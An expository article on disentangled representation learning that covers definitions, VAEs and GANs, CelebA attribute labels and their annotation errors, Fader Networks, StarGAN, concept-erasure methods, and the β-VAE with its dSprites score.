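# Disentangled representations: separating known factors, and how that differs from finding unlabelled features in a trained network

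## What a disentangled representation is, and what counts as a known factor

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to build models that represent each underlying property of the data separately. A computer receives a photograph of a face as a grid of pixel values. The person's gender, hair colour and glasses each affect many pixels, and lighting and pose affect the same pixels too, so no single pixel shows any one of these properties. A model with a disentangled representation would turn the photograph into a short list of numbers in which one number tracks hair colour, another tracks whether the person wears glasses, and so on.

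Interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute, includes the related problem of finding which properties a network represents, and where, when nobody designed it to keep them apart. The two fields share much of their mathematics and differ mainly in what researchers know at the start. Disentanglement researchers usually have a list of the properties that a good representation should separate, while researchers studying a finished language model have no such list.

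A *representation*, or *code*, is the list of numbers a model produces from an input. A *factor of variation*, or *factor*, is a property that differs between examples, here gender, hair colour and glasses. A *label* is the recorded value of a factor for one example, such as "glasses: yes" for one photograph. An *attribute* is a factor that people have annotated on images, usually as yes or no, such as "blond hair".

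### One face, two codes

Two of the three factors are enough to show what entanglement means. Let *h* be +1 for blond hair and −1 for dark hair, and let *g* be +1 for glasses and −1 for no glasses. Code A stores the pair (*h*, *g*), while Code B stores their sum and difference, (*h* + *g*, *h* − *g*).

| Face | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, glasses | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Blond, no glasses | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
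| Dark, glasses | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Dark, no glasses | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The two codes hold the same information, since half the sum of code B's numbers gives *h* and half their difference gives *g*. But each number in code A represents only one factor, whereas putting glasses on a face changes both numbers in code B. A first number of 0 in code B could describe either a blond person without glasses or a dark-haired person with them.

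Code B still has a regular structure. Adding glasses moves it by (2, −2) whatever the hair colour, and changing the hair from dark to blond moves it by (2, 2) with or without glasses. Each of these vectors is a *direction*, meaning that moving the code along it changes one property. In code A, the directions coincide with the axes.

Researchers test whether a code contains a factor by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one factor from the code. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear kind, which computes a weighted sum of the code's numbers and compares it with a threshold. A linear probe for glasses works perfectly on both codes, using the second number in code A and the first number minus the second in code B. A perfect probe therefore shows that a factor is easy to read from the code,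 but not that the factor has a number to itself.

### The aim and its ancestry

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave the aim its modern form by contrasting it with the older aim of building invariant features, which ignore variation that is irrelevant to the task. Engineers of recognition systems had mostly wanted features of this kind. But the same variation can be irrelevant to one task and essential to another. For example, a program that recognises people should ignore glasses, while one that checks passport photographs for glasses has to detect them. Because one rarely knows beforehand which variation will matter, and one set of features may serve several tasks, Bengio, Courville and Vincent concluded that the robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible and discard little of the information in the data. They expected the separation to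 be learned from large amounts of unlabelled data, and they described the factors as "a priori unknown". The original aim did not include a predefined list of factors. Researchers introduced such lists for experiments, because they could not score a separation without first deciding which factors should be separate.

*Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the early example of faces, where a person's identity can dominate the pixels of a photograph even when the task is to recognise the expression. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds the criterion that a simple transformation of the code, such as a linear one, should recover each factor, ideally from only a few of the code's elements. Code A meets this criterion slightly better than code B because it needs one element per factor instead of two.

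One precursor of the idea is the *factorial code*, which Horace Barlow had argued was useful for brains and machines. In a factorial code the components are statistically independent, so the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (Ridgeway, 2016) illustrates this with four shapes and four colours. Each shape and each colour has probability 1/4, and each pairing has probability 1/16. Removing a single pairing from the data set makes shape and colour dependent. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a training method. Each unit of the code had a predictor that estimated its value from the other units, and training pushed the unit towards values that were hard to predict.

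Testing for independence distinguishes the two face codes if hair colour and glasses are independent and each value is equally common. Code A is then factorial and code B is not, because a first number of 2 in code B forces the second to be 0. The test fails with other distributions. If *h* and *g* followed independent bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference would also be independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved that this problem is general in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Real factors are also often dependent. Ridgeway gives the example of gender and facial hair, where a model that treats the two as independent will generate bearded women as often as bearded men.

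### Definitions that disagree

Disentanglement has no generally accepted definition. Locatello and colleagues noted this in 2020. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) calls the definitions "quite entangled", and Almudévar and Ortega noted the lack of an accepted definition again in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024).

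The disagreement starts with the slogan "one factor, one number", for which Almudévar and Ortega find two different requirements in the literature. Some researchers require that changing one number in the code correspond to changing one factor. Others require that changing one factor alter only one number. A code that stores glasses twice, as (*h*, *g*, *g*), meets the first requirement but fails the second. A code that numbers the four faces 0, 1, 2 and 3 fails the first because its only number mixes both factors, but meets the second because changing either factor alters only that number.

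In 2018 Ridgeway and Mozer, and independently Eastwood and Williams, split disentanglement into three separately measurable properties. *Modularity* means that each number in the code captures at most one factor, *compactness* that each factor is captured by a single number, and *explicitness* that the code retains the information about all the factors. Some researchers use a stricter version of explicitness, which also requires that a linear transformation be enough to read out the factors.

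*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts instead with transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone, an approach borrowed from physics. Its standard example is a small grid on which one object moves up, down, left or right and changes hue in steps around a colour circle. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. Horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes each form a *group*, meaning that one can chain the transformations and undo them. Together, these three groups make up the symmetry group of this world.

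The formal definition follows the path from world to code. Let *f* be the map that takes a state of the world *w*, through the image it produces, to the model's code. The code is disentangled with respect to a given division of the symmetry group into subgroups if three conditions hold:

1. Every transformation *t* of the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart: *f*(*t* · *w*) = *t* · *f*(*w*).
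3. The space of codes splits into subspaces, one per subgroup, and each subspace changes only under its own subgroup.

For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues gave a code that satisfies all three. It places the horizontal position, the vertical position and the hue each on its own circle, so one step in the world rotates one circle by a fixed amount. A point on a circle takes two real numbers, so this code uses six numbers for three factors, which the definition allows. The definition also doesn't require the subspaces to line up with the axes. Code B is therefore disentangled in this sense, because glasses and hair colour each move it along a separate line. A code would fail if glasses shifted blond faces in one direction and dark-haired faces in another. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) requires only that a code represent the factors orthogonally, and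 code B also meets this definition because its two directions are at right angles.

The definition also rules out some separations that look natural, such as representing rotations of an object about three axes in three separate subspaces. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another leaves the object in a different orientation from the same turns in reverse order. The three kinds of rotation are therefore not independent subgroups, and they have to share one subspace.

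The symmetry definition makes precise what it means to separate factors, but it leaves open which factors to separate. The grid world can be divided into horizontal position, vertical position and colour, or into position and colour, and some instances allow divisions that mix position with colour. Higgins and colleagues call the mixed divisions unnatural. They assumed for their paper that someone supplies a useful division, and suggested that an agent could discover one by acting on the world. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that unsupervised separation is meaningful only given a definition of a factor that does not depend on people. Its proposal relies on factors having orthogonal influence, whereas much earlier work relied on statistical independence. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise defines factors by how they act on the observations. The choice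 of division has mattered less in experiments than one might expect, because the strict formulation often applies only to toy data sets with predefined factors, as *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) observes.

### Two kinds of model

Much of the work on disentanglement uses the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced. It consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image *x* into a small cloud of possible codes, with a mean and a spread for each number. The program draws one code *z* at random from the cloud, and the decoder turns *z* back into an image. Training maximises the average over the data of

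E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud *q*(*z*|*x*) lies from a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), usually an independent bell curve for each number. Encoding more information about the image raises this penalty, so training limits how much the encoder keeps. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and take the mean of the cloud as the representation. The formula has no terms for gender, hair or glasses, but researchers who use the disentangling variants hope that pushing the numbers to be independent will align them with such factors.

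A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) works from the other end. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator *G*, which turns a random code *z* into an image, against a discriminator *D*, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) gives the contest as

min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

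In the ideal solution, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The trained generator has a space of codes in which one can look for directions, such as one that adds glasses to the generated face. A GAN has no encoder, as Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*. To edit a real photograph, one must therefore first search for a code that generates it, which is difficult.

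### CelebA and its forty attributes

For faces, the labels usually come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Liu, Luo and colleagues assembled it to train attribute classifiers in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). According to the official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image is labelled with forty yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five facial landmarks.

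The running example doesn't fit the list exactly. Glasses correspond to one attribute, "eyeglasses", and gender is reduced to "male", yes or no. Hair colour, which in ordinary speech is a single factor, is split into four attributes (black, blond, brown and gray), and red hair isn't listed. Other attributes on the list are "attractive", "young", "pointy nose" and "heavy makeup".

All these labels record how a face looked to an annotator, so "male" is a stranger's judgement of a photograph, not the pictured person's own statement. Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" did the work and don't describe its instructions. To measure how far such judgements agree, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently annotate 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses, 23 for male,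 101 for blond hair and 284 for brown hair. For high cheekbones they disagreed on 512, about as many as if both had decided by coin flip. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95 percent agreement.

Even the three disputes over eyeglasses were about what the label meant, since the glasses sat on top of the person's head and one annotator counted them while the other did not. Wu and colleagues also rechecked the labels that come with CelebA for the twelve most consistent attributes. Among images marked "yes" for an attribute, they judged the label wrong in 3 percent of cases for eyeglasses, 4 percent for male, 17 percent for gray hair and 43 percent for bald. Among images marked as not bald, the error rate was only 0.4 percent.

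Later papers that sort the CelebA attributes by subjectivity don't fully agree. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes male and eyeglasses as objective, blond hair and young as semi-subjective, and attractive as subjective. It also classes "no beard" as objective, while *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) classes it as subjective, citing the large errors in CelebA's own labels as evidence.

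Artificial data sets avoid the labelling errors, but people still choose the factors. In MPI3D-toy, one of the data sets Chi and colleagues used to test their method, seven factors describe each scene: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and the object's position along two axes. The values are exact because the people who created the scenes set them. They also decided which seven factors would vary, and that the object's position would count as two factors and its colour as one. A "known factor" is therefore one that someone chose to list and whose values were recorded. A model may still represent the same images using different factors.

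### Where the labels enter

Methods described as disentanglement, or something close to it, differ in when they use such lists, if at all. Some use labels to train the model, some use them only to score it, some use them to search a network whose weights are fixed, and some don't use them. Liu and colleagues' attribute-prediction network illustrates three of these cases. They first trained it to tell eight thousand people apart, without attribute labels, and then trained it further on the attributes.

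That further training is an example of using labels during training, because the attribute labels changed the network's weights. Afterwards, the tenth of the neurons most useful for a given attribute gave 90 percent of the original performance on that attribute. Higgins and colleagues wrote that most early attempts at disentangling also needed prior knowledge of the factors, which they thought was unrealistic in most real settings.

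Some disentanglement methods, however, train without factor labels. Locatello and colleagues studied six methods based on VAEs, none of which uses factor labels in its training objective. Researchers use the labels afterwards to score how well the code matches the true factors. Chi and colleagues (2026) follow the same pattern. Their training objective has one term for generating images and one that discourages overlap between parts of the code, and they then report scores on three data sets with known factors. Using labels for scoring can still influence which models researchers keep. Locatello and colleagues found that they could not reliably identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors.

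A probe uses labels after training to test what information a network has kept, without changing the network. Liu and colleagues trained their network to recognise identities and, before training it on any attribute labels, measured how well classifiers could predict attributes from its different layers. The top layer did better than the lower ones on attributes tied to identity, such as gender. It did relatively worse on expressions, hats and sunglasses, which fits its training, because a person's identity doesn't change when they put on sunglasses.

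In an early example of a search without attribute labels, Liu and colleagues also chose individual neurons in the same network, sorted the face images into those with high, medium and low responses to each neuron, and averaged the faces in each group. The average face changed smoothly in apparent gender for one neuron and in race for another, and people could easily name the change. CelebA's "male" labels could be used to check the name people gave the gender neuron, but CelebA has no labels for checking a neuron whose averaged faces match none of its forty attributes. Sparse autoencoders carry out this kind of search on language models at a much larger scale, where a network may store more features than it has dimensions.

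## Labels during training: Fader Networks and face attributes

A program that adds glasses to a photographed face should change the pixels around the eyes and leave the rest of the face alone. It could learn to do this from pairs of photographs showing the same person with and without glasses, but such pairs are expensive to collect, and for gender they hardly exist. Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, trained an editor without pairs, using separate CelebA photographs and their yes-or-no labels. The name refers to the sliders on an audio mixing console, because the user can turn an attribute such as age up or down.

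### Earlier ways of reserving a place for a factor

Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, generated their training faces from a 3D model, so they could vary one factor at a time. Of the 200 numbers in their variational autoencoder's code, they reserved one for the face's horizontal angle, one for its elevation and one for the direction of the light. The other 197 were for everything else, including identity, shape and expression. Each training batch contained 20 images. In a batch where only the light moved, they replaced every number except the light number with its average over the batch before passing the code to the decoder. The decoder could then use only the light number to reproduce the differences between the 20 images.

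This procedure requires knowing which factor varies in each batch, but it doesn't need recorded angles. Kulkarni and colleagues stressed that they gave the network no target values, whereas Lample and colleagues classed the method as fully supervised because it models known transformations. The method also needs images in which one chosen factor changes and the others stay fixed, which a collection of celebrity photographs doesn't supply.

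Cheung, Livezey and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, needed only a label for each image. They divided an autoencoder's code into label units *ŷ*, which had to predict the label, and free units *z*, which could hold whatever else the decoder needed. Training minimised the reconstruction error, the classification error and a third term,

*C* = ½ Σ*ᵢⱼ* cov(*ŷᵢ*, *zⱼ*)²,

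which penalises any covariance between a label unit and a free unit. The method can also use unlabelled images, for which one simply drops the classification term.

On a set of faces with seven labelled expressions, the free units came to represent the person's identity, and changing the label units changed the expression of people the network had never seen. When Cheung and colleagues removed the penalty, changing the label units did nothing to the image, because information about the expression had spread over the hundreds of free units and the decoder used that instead. Limiting the network to fewer than ten free units could also prevent this, but it made training much more difficult.

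### The Fader Network step by step

A Fader Network has the same problem to solve. Its *encoder* *E* takes a photograph *x* of 256 by 256 pixels through seven convolutional layers, each of which halves the width and height, and produces 512 grids of 2 by 2, or 2,048 numbers. The *decoder* *D* reverses these steps. Each of its layers also receives the attribute values *y*, with every attribute written as [1, 0] or [0, 1]. The first training objective is to rebuild each of the *m* training photographs from its code and its true labels:

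(1/*m*) Σ ‖*D*(*E*(*x*), *y*) − *x*‖².

With this objective alone, the decoder learns to ignore *y*. Suppose that, for the two-factor faces of the previous section, the encoder outputs code A, (*h*, *g*), where *h* stands for hair colour and *g* for glasses. The decoder then receives the value for glasses both in the code and as a label, and nothing in the objective favours the label. If a user later changes the label to "no glasses", the decoder still draws glasses because the code contains them.

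If the encoder outputs only *h*, a blond person with glasses and a blond person without them get the same code. A decoder that ignored the label would produce the same image for both, and the image with the lowest squared error would be a blend of the two, with half-transparent glasses. The decoder can reduce the error further only by using the label. The same applies to gender. If the code carries no information about it, photographs labelled male and female can share a code, and the decoder needs the label to determine which face to draw.

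The training set has no two versions of the same photograph, so Lample and colleagues could not simply require that both versions get the same code. They added a third network, the *discriminator*, which tries to predict the attributes from the code. Its loss is

−(1/*m*) Σ log *P*(*y*|*E*(*x*)),

which is small when it assigns high probability to the correct labels. The encoder and decoder together minimise

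(1/*m*) Σ [ ‖*D*(*E*(*x*), *y*) − *x*‖² − λ log *P*(1 − *y*|*E*(*x*)) ].

Here 1 − *y* is the wrong answer for every attribute, so the second term is lower when the code leads the discriminator to the wrong answer. For a face with glasses, a discriminator that gives "glasses" a probability of 0.9 adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the encoder's loss before weighting by λ. At a probability of 0.5, it adds only about 0.7. The encoder could lower the loss further by making the discriminator reliably wrong, but the discriminator could then improve by reversing its answers. Ideally, training ends with a code from which the discriminator can do no better than guess. The encoder and discriminator are trained against each other as in a GAN, except that the discriminator receives codes instead of images.

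The weight λ balances the two aims. Setting it too high removes too much information from the code and blurs the images, while setting it too low means that changing an attribute has little effect. Lample and colleagues started with λ = 0, which makes the model an ordinary autoencoder, and raised it linearly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps. They called this schedule critical, because without it the discriminator's signal disturbed the encoder too much even at low weights.

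The Fader Networks researchers also used labels to choose between trained models. After each pass through the data, they swapped the attributes of the validation images and checked whether a separately trained attribute classifier recognised the new values. They then made the final choice by looking at swapped images.

The resulting separation is narrower than the one Bengio, Courville and Vincent had in mind. Each listed attribute has its own input that the user fills in, so the encoder doesn't have to find a place for it. The 2,048 numbers of the code hold identity, pose, lighting and background together, and no part of the objective separates these factors.

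Although the labels are binary, the user can enter values between or beyond the two extremes. In a second experiment, on photographs of flowers, raising the "pink" value turned flowers pink and lowering it turned pink flowers yellow or orange, even though the label "not pink" doesn't specify any other colour.

### How convincing the edits were

Lample and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare their model with IcGAN (*invertible conditional GAN*), which first trains a GAN that receives attribute labels and then trains an encoder to find codes for real photographs. The comparison covered the three attributes the models shared: open mouth, smile and glasses. To measure naturalness, workers judged whether an image was a real photograph or computer-generated. To measure accuracy, they judged whether the person in the image had the attribute. Each percentage below is based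 on 100 images, and ten workers judged each image.

| Images | Natural: mouth | Natural: smile | Natural: glasses | Accurate: mouth | Accurate: smile | Accurate: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 97.6 |
| IcGAN, unchanged | 22.7 | 21.7 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| IcGAN, swapped | 11.4 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 47.5 |
| Fader Network, unchanged | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
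| Fader Network, swapped | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 |

IcGAN's accuracy on mouths and smiles was 10 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because its edits changed almost nothing and workers saw the original mouth or smile nine times out of ten. The Fader Network did much better, but its weaknesses differed by attribute. Workers could tell whether a face was smiling more often in its edited images than in real photographs (97.1 against 88.3 percent), yet fewer than a third of those edited images passed as real. Its swapped mouths usually looked real, but workers did not see the intended change in a third of cases. A single score would have hidden these differences.

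The workers did not rate changes of gender, which Lample and colleagues showed only in example images. No one measured whether an edited face still looked like the same person. Lample and colleagues thought this unnecessary because the model reconstructed unedited test photographs closely, with an error of 0.0009 against IcGAN's 0.028. That is weak evidence that edited faces still look like the same person, since changing a label can alter more than the named attribute.

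Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) faced this problem in *Gender Slopes* when they used a Fader Network to test commercial image classifiers for gender bias. They wanted series of faces that differed only in how masculine or feminine they looked. But attributes such as smiling and youth can be correlated with gender in the training data, so they also trained the network on labels for those attributes and held those attributes fixed while changing gender. They kept only the changes to facial skin, leaving the hair and background untouched. The classifiers returned labels such as "nurse" more often for the more feminine versions.

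### StarGAN and the finished image

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) also trained on attribute labels but applied the adversarial test to the edited image. Its generator *G* receives a photograph *x* and a target label *c*, such as "blond". A discriminator then estimates whether the output is a real photograph and which attribute values it shows. If the hair is still dark, the second estimate raises the generator's loss, so the generator has to use the label. To preserve the rest of the face, *StarGAN* also trains the generator to undo its own edit by penalising the difference between *x* and *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *c*′), where *c*′ is the photograph's original label.

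StarGAN's training objective does not require an internal code without hair colour or gender, so the method edits known attributes but disentangles a representation only in a loose sense. Lample and colleagues had tested the code rather than the edited image because they assumed that removing an attribute from the code would conflict less with staying close to the input photograph than making the edited image match other training photographs would.

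The CelebA version of StarGAN handled black, blond and brown hair, gender and age with one generator. Earlier methods needed a separate generator for every ordered pair of image categories, so four categories required twelve. In a study, 146 Mechanical Turk workers compared StarGAN's images with those from three older methods. StarGAN won 66.2 percent of the votes for hair colour and 70.6 percent for ageing, but only 39.1 percent for gender, where the runner-up won 31.4 percent. The study did not include Fader Networks, so it doesn't show whether testing the code or testing the image works better.

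Choi and colleagues also trained a single StarGAN model on both CelebA and a second collection with labels for facial expressions. An extra input specified which collection's labels to use. When they requested an expression but set this input to CelebA, the model made the person older, because the unused CelebA entries were all zero and a zero for "young" means old. StarGAN produces only one result for each photograph and target label. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), its successor, StarGAN v2, replaced the labels with style codes, which represent different looks within one category.

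### What the discriminator misses

A discriminator that fails during training doesn't prove that the attribute information is gone from the code, although Lample and colleagues took their edited images as confirmation that the code no longer depended on the attributes. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained a network to predict a tweet's sentiment while training an adversary to predict the writer's race from the network's code, using race labels inferred from dialect and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

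By the end of training the adversary was right 49.0 percent of the time, so the information seemed to have been completely removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same codes. It was right 56.0 percent of the time, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any adversary the figure had been 64.5 percent, so the method had removed only some of the information. Larger adversaries did not help in this case. Using five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

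The Fader Network's training procedure can fail in the same way. In principle, the encoder should be trained against the best possible discriminator for its current codes. Lample and colleagues considered it unreasonable to compute that discriminator at every step, so they used the current one as an approximation. The encoder therefore learns to remove the attribute information that this changing discriminator can detect, and a new classifier trained on the finished codes may detect some that it missed. In face editing, a small amount of remaining information may do little harm as long as the decoder relies mainly on the label. It matters more when the purpose is to keep a hiring or credit system from using gender or race.

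The size of the leak in Elazar and Goldberg's data is less certain. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the experiments for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). After adversarial training, new classifiers still reached between 53 and 54 percent on held-out tweets from the original collection. On other collections they mostly fell to around 50 percent, and so did classifiers trained on codes from a network without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned patterns peculiar to one sample, and asked for tests on new samples and other kinds of text. They did not repeat the race experiment, and they accepted the main point that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute.

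### Removal without an adversary

Some later researchers dropped the adversarial training and computed the removal directly. The method in *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the code, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps because the attribute can often still be predicted from other directions. In code B, (*h* + *g*, *h* − *g*), removing the direction for glasses leaves (*h*, *h*), which keeps the hair colour but has no information about glasses.

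*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It proves that linear classifiers that minimise a convex loss, such as the usual cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average code. In code B, faces with glasses average (1, −1) and faces without them average (−1, 1). After the removal, both averages are (0, 0). The formula makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the codes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no attribute.

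A nonlinear classifier can recover an attribute even when the average code is the same for people with and without it. For example, a code might be a single number that is −2 or +2, equally often, for people with glasses and 0 for everyone else. Both groups average 0, but squaring the number gives 4 for people with glasses and 0 for everyone else. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that suitable nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover attributes after earlier removal methods, including adversarial ones and methods designed to resist nonlinear classifiers.

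Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, minimises the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the code and functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if code and attribute are independent. With only linear functions, it reduces to the sum of squared covariances that Cheung and colleagues penalised in 2014. Obliviator removes the attribute gradually, so Akbari and colleagues could track how much useful information was lost along the way. Representations from more capable language models lost less, and they describe these representations as better disentangled. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a similar loss of useful information with a different method, in which keeping fewer dimensions of the code made an attribute harder to recover.

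Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, returned to the design of the Fader Network, with an encoder and a decoder that receives the label, and applied it to the representations of language models. They replaced the discriminator with the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion. Their analysis also explains why the two aims of a Fader Network belong together. Let *X* be the input, *C* the attribute and *Z* the code. If *Z* is independent of *C*, then

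*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*X*|*C*) − *H*(*X*|*Z*, *C*),

where *I* is the information that two quantities share and *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the first quantity once the others are known. The data fix the first term on the right. The second is zero if the decoder can rebuild the input exactly from the code and the label. A code that meets both aims perfectly therefore keeps as much information about the input as any code without the attribute can.

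Simai and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, removing gender while trying to preserve information about each person's profession. When a new classifier could predict gender with only about 56 percent accuracy, roughly chance, another could still predict profession with about 74 percent accuracy. At a similar level of removal, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 61 percent, even though Obliviator used profession labels. The theory doesn't guarantee that training reaches perfect independence, and it assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping.

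All these methods need someone to name the attribute and label examples of it. Lample and colleagues based their discriminator partly on Schmidhuber's 1992 method, which used no labels, but theirs predicts labelled attributes. For this reason, *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) classes Fader Networks as supervised. Lample and colleagues placed Fader Networks halfway between methods that learn from examples of the finished edit and methods that receive no attributes. They called the task without attributes "considerably harder" than their own and thought such methods might have difficulty discovering high-level concepts such as gender or age.

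## No labels in training, labels in scoring: the β-VAE

In 2017, the same year as Fader Networks, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues tried in *β-VAE* to separate factors without attribute labels, a task Lample and colleagues had called considerably harder. Their method changes a single number in the objective of the variational autoencoder. The model trains on images alone. Researchers use labels afterwards to check whether the numbers in the code match the factors they had in mind, and sometimes to decide which settings to keep.

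### A heavier penalty on the code

Averaged over the training images, the β-VAE maximises

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE's objective from the first section, a reconstruction term minus the KL penalty. Under *p*(*z*), each number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and width 1. The β-VAE uses a β above 1, which penalizes the same distance from *p*(*z*) more heavily.

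The penalty is a sum with one part for each number in the code. If the encoder gives a number the mean μ and the spread σ, that number's part is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number that carries no information has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, and its penalty is zero. If a number instead encodes glasses, with μ = 1 for faces with glasses, μ = −1 for faces without them, and σ = 0.5, its penalty before multiplying by β is 0.82 nats per image (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). With β = 1, encoding glasses improves the overall objective if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 0.82 on average. With β = 4, the improvement has to exceed 3.27. A larger β therefore lowers the code's *capacity*, the amount of information it can carry about the image, and the code no longer includes properties that contribute little to the reconstruction.

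Raising β makes the images blurrier. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for a model trained to its optimum, raising β never increases the KL term and never improves the reconstruction term. Higgins and colleagues noticed that factors that change few pixels disappeared first. Thin spectacle frames could be such a factor.

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a tight code would also be a disentangled one. At least some of the factors that generate the images are independent, the penalty favours independent numbers, and limited capacity favours an efficient description, so a code that gives each independent factor its own number should do well on the training objective. In their experiments, disentanglement was best at intermediate values of β. When β was too low, the code had room for entangled solutions, and when it was too high,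 the code had too little capacity for the factors and mixed them.

Sikka and colleagues gave another reason to expect a best value of β. The penalty favours codes whose numbers are independent given a single image. But factors that are independent across the data usually become dependent once the image is known. For example, if we know that two otherwise independent numbers add up to 10, learning one reveals the other. In a simple linear model they could analyse exactly, the true factors were easiest to infer at a finite β.

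### Shapes whose factors are all known

To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues needed images whose factors they knew completely, so they generated their own. Each image in their data set, now known as dSprites, is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white heart, oval or square on a black background. The shape has one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

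Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, had already used the same images and the same objective. They chose closely spaced values for each factor, so that one step changes only a few pixels. When they used fewer, more widely spaced values, disentanglement got worse. A model trained on about 55 percent of the images, with the fine steps kept, still separated the factors, so the smaller data set does not fully explain the decline. The success on dSprites therefore depends partly on how people designed the data.

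A β-VAE with β = 4 and a code of ten numbers used five of them: one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for orientation. The other five carried almost no information, and none of the ten was devoted to shape. The two orientation numbers went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, which matches the symmetry of each shape. They tracked how the shape looked, and an oval or a square can look the same at different labelled angles.

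The score that Higgins and colleagues devised, usually called the β-VAE score, works as follows:

1. Choose one factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate two images with the same size and random values of the other factors. Encode both, and take the absolute difference between the two codes, number by number.
3. Repeat this for many pairs and average the differences.
4. Train a linear classifier to infer from the averages which factor was held fixed.

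In a disentangled code, the number for size hardly differs within pairs of equal size, so the classifier's task is easy. The score is the classifier's accuracy. Higgins and colleagues tested four factors and left out shape, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Code | β-VAE score on dSprites (%) |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100 |
| Network of Kulkarni and colleagues | 99.3 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2 |
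| Principal component analysis | 84.9 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6 |
| Raw pixels | 45.8 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 |
| Independent component analysis | 42.0 |

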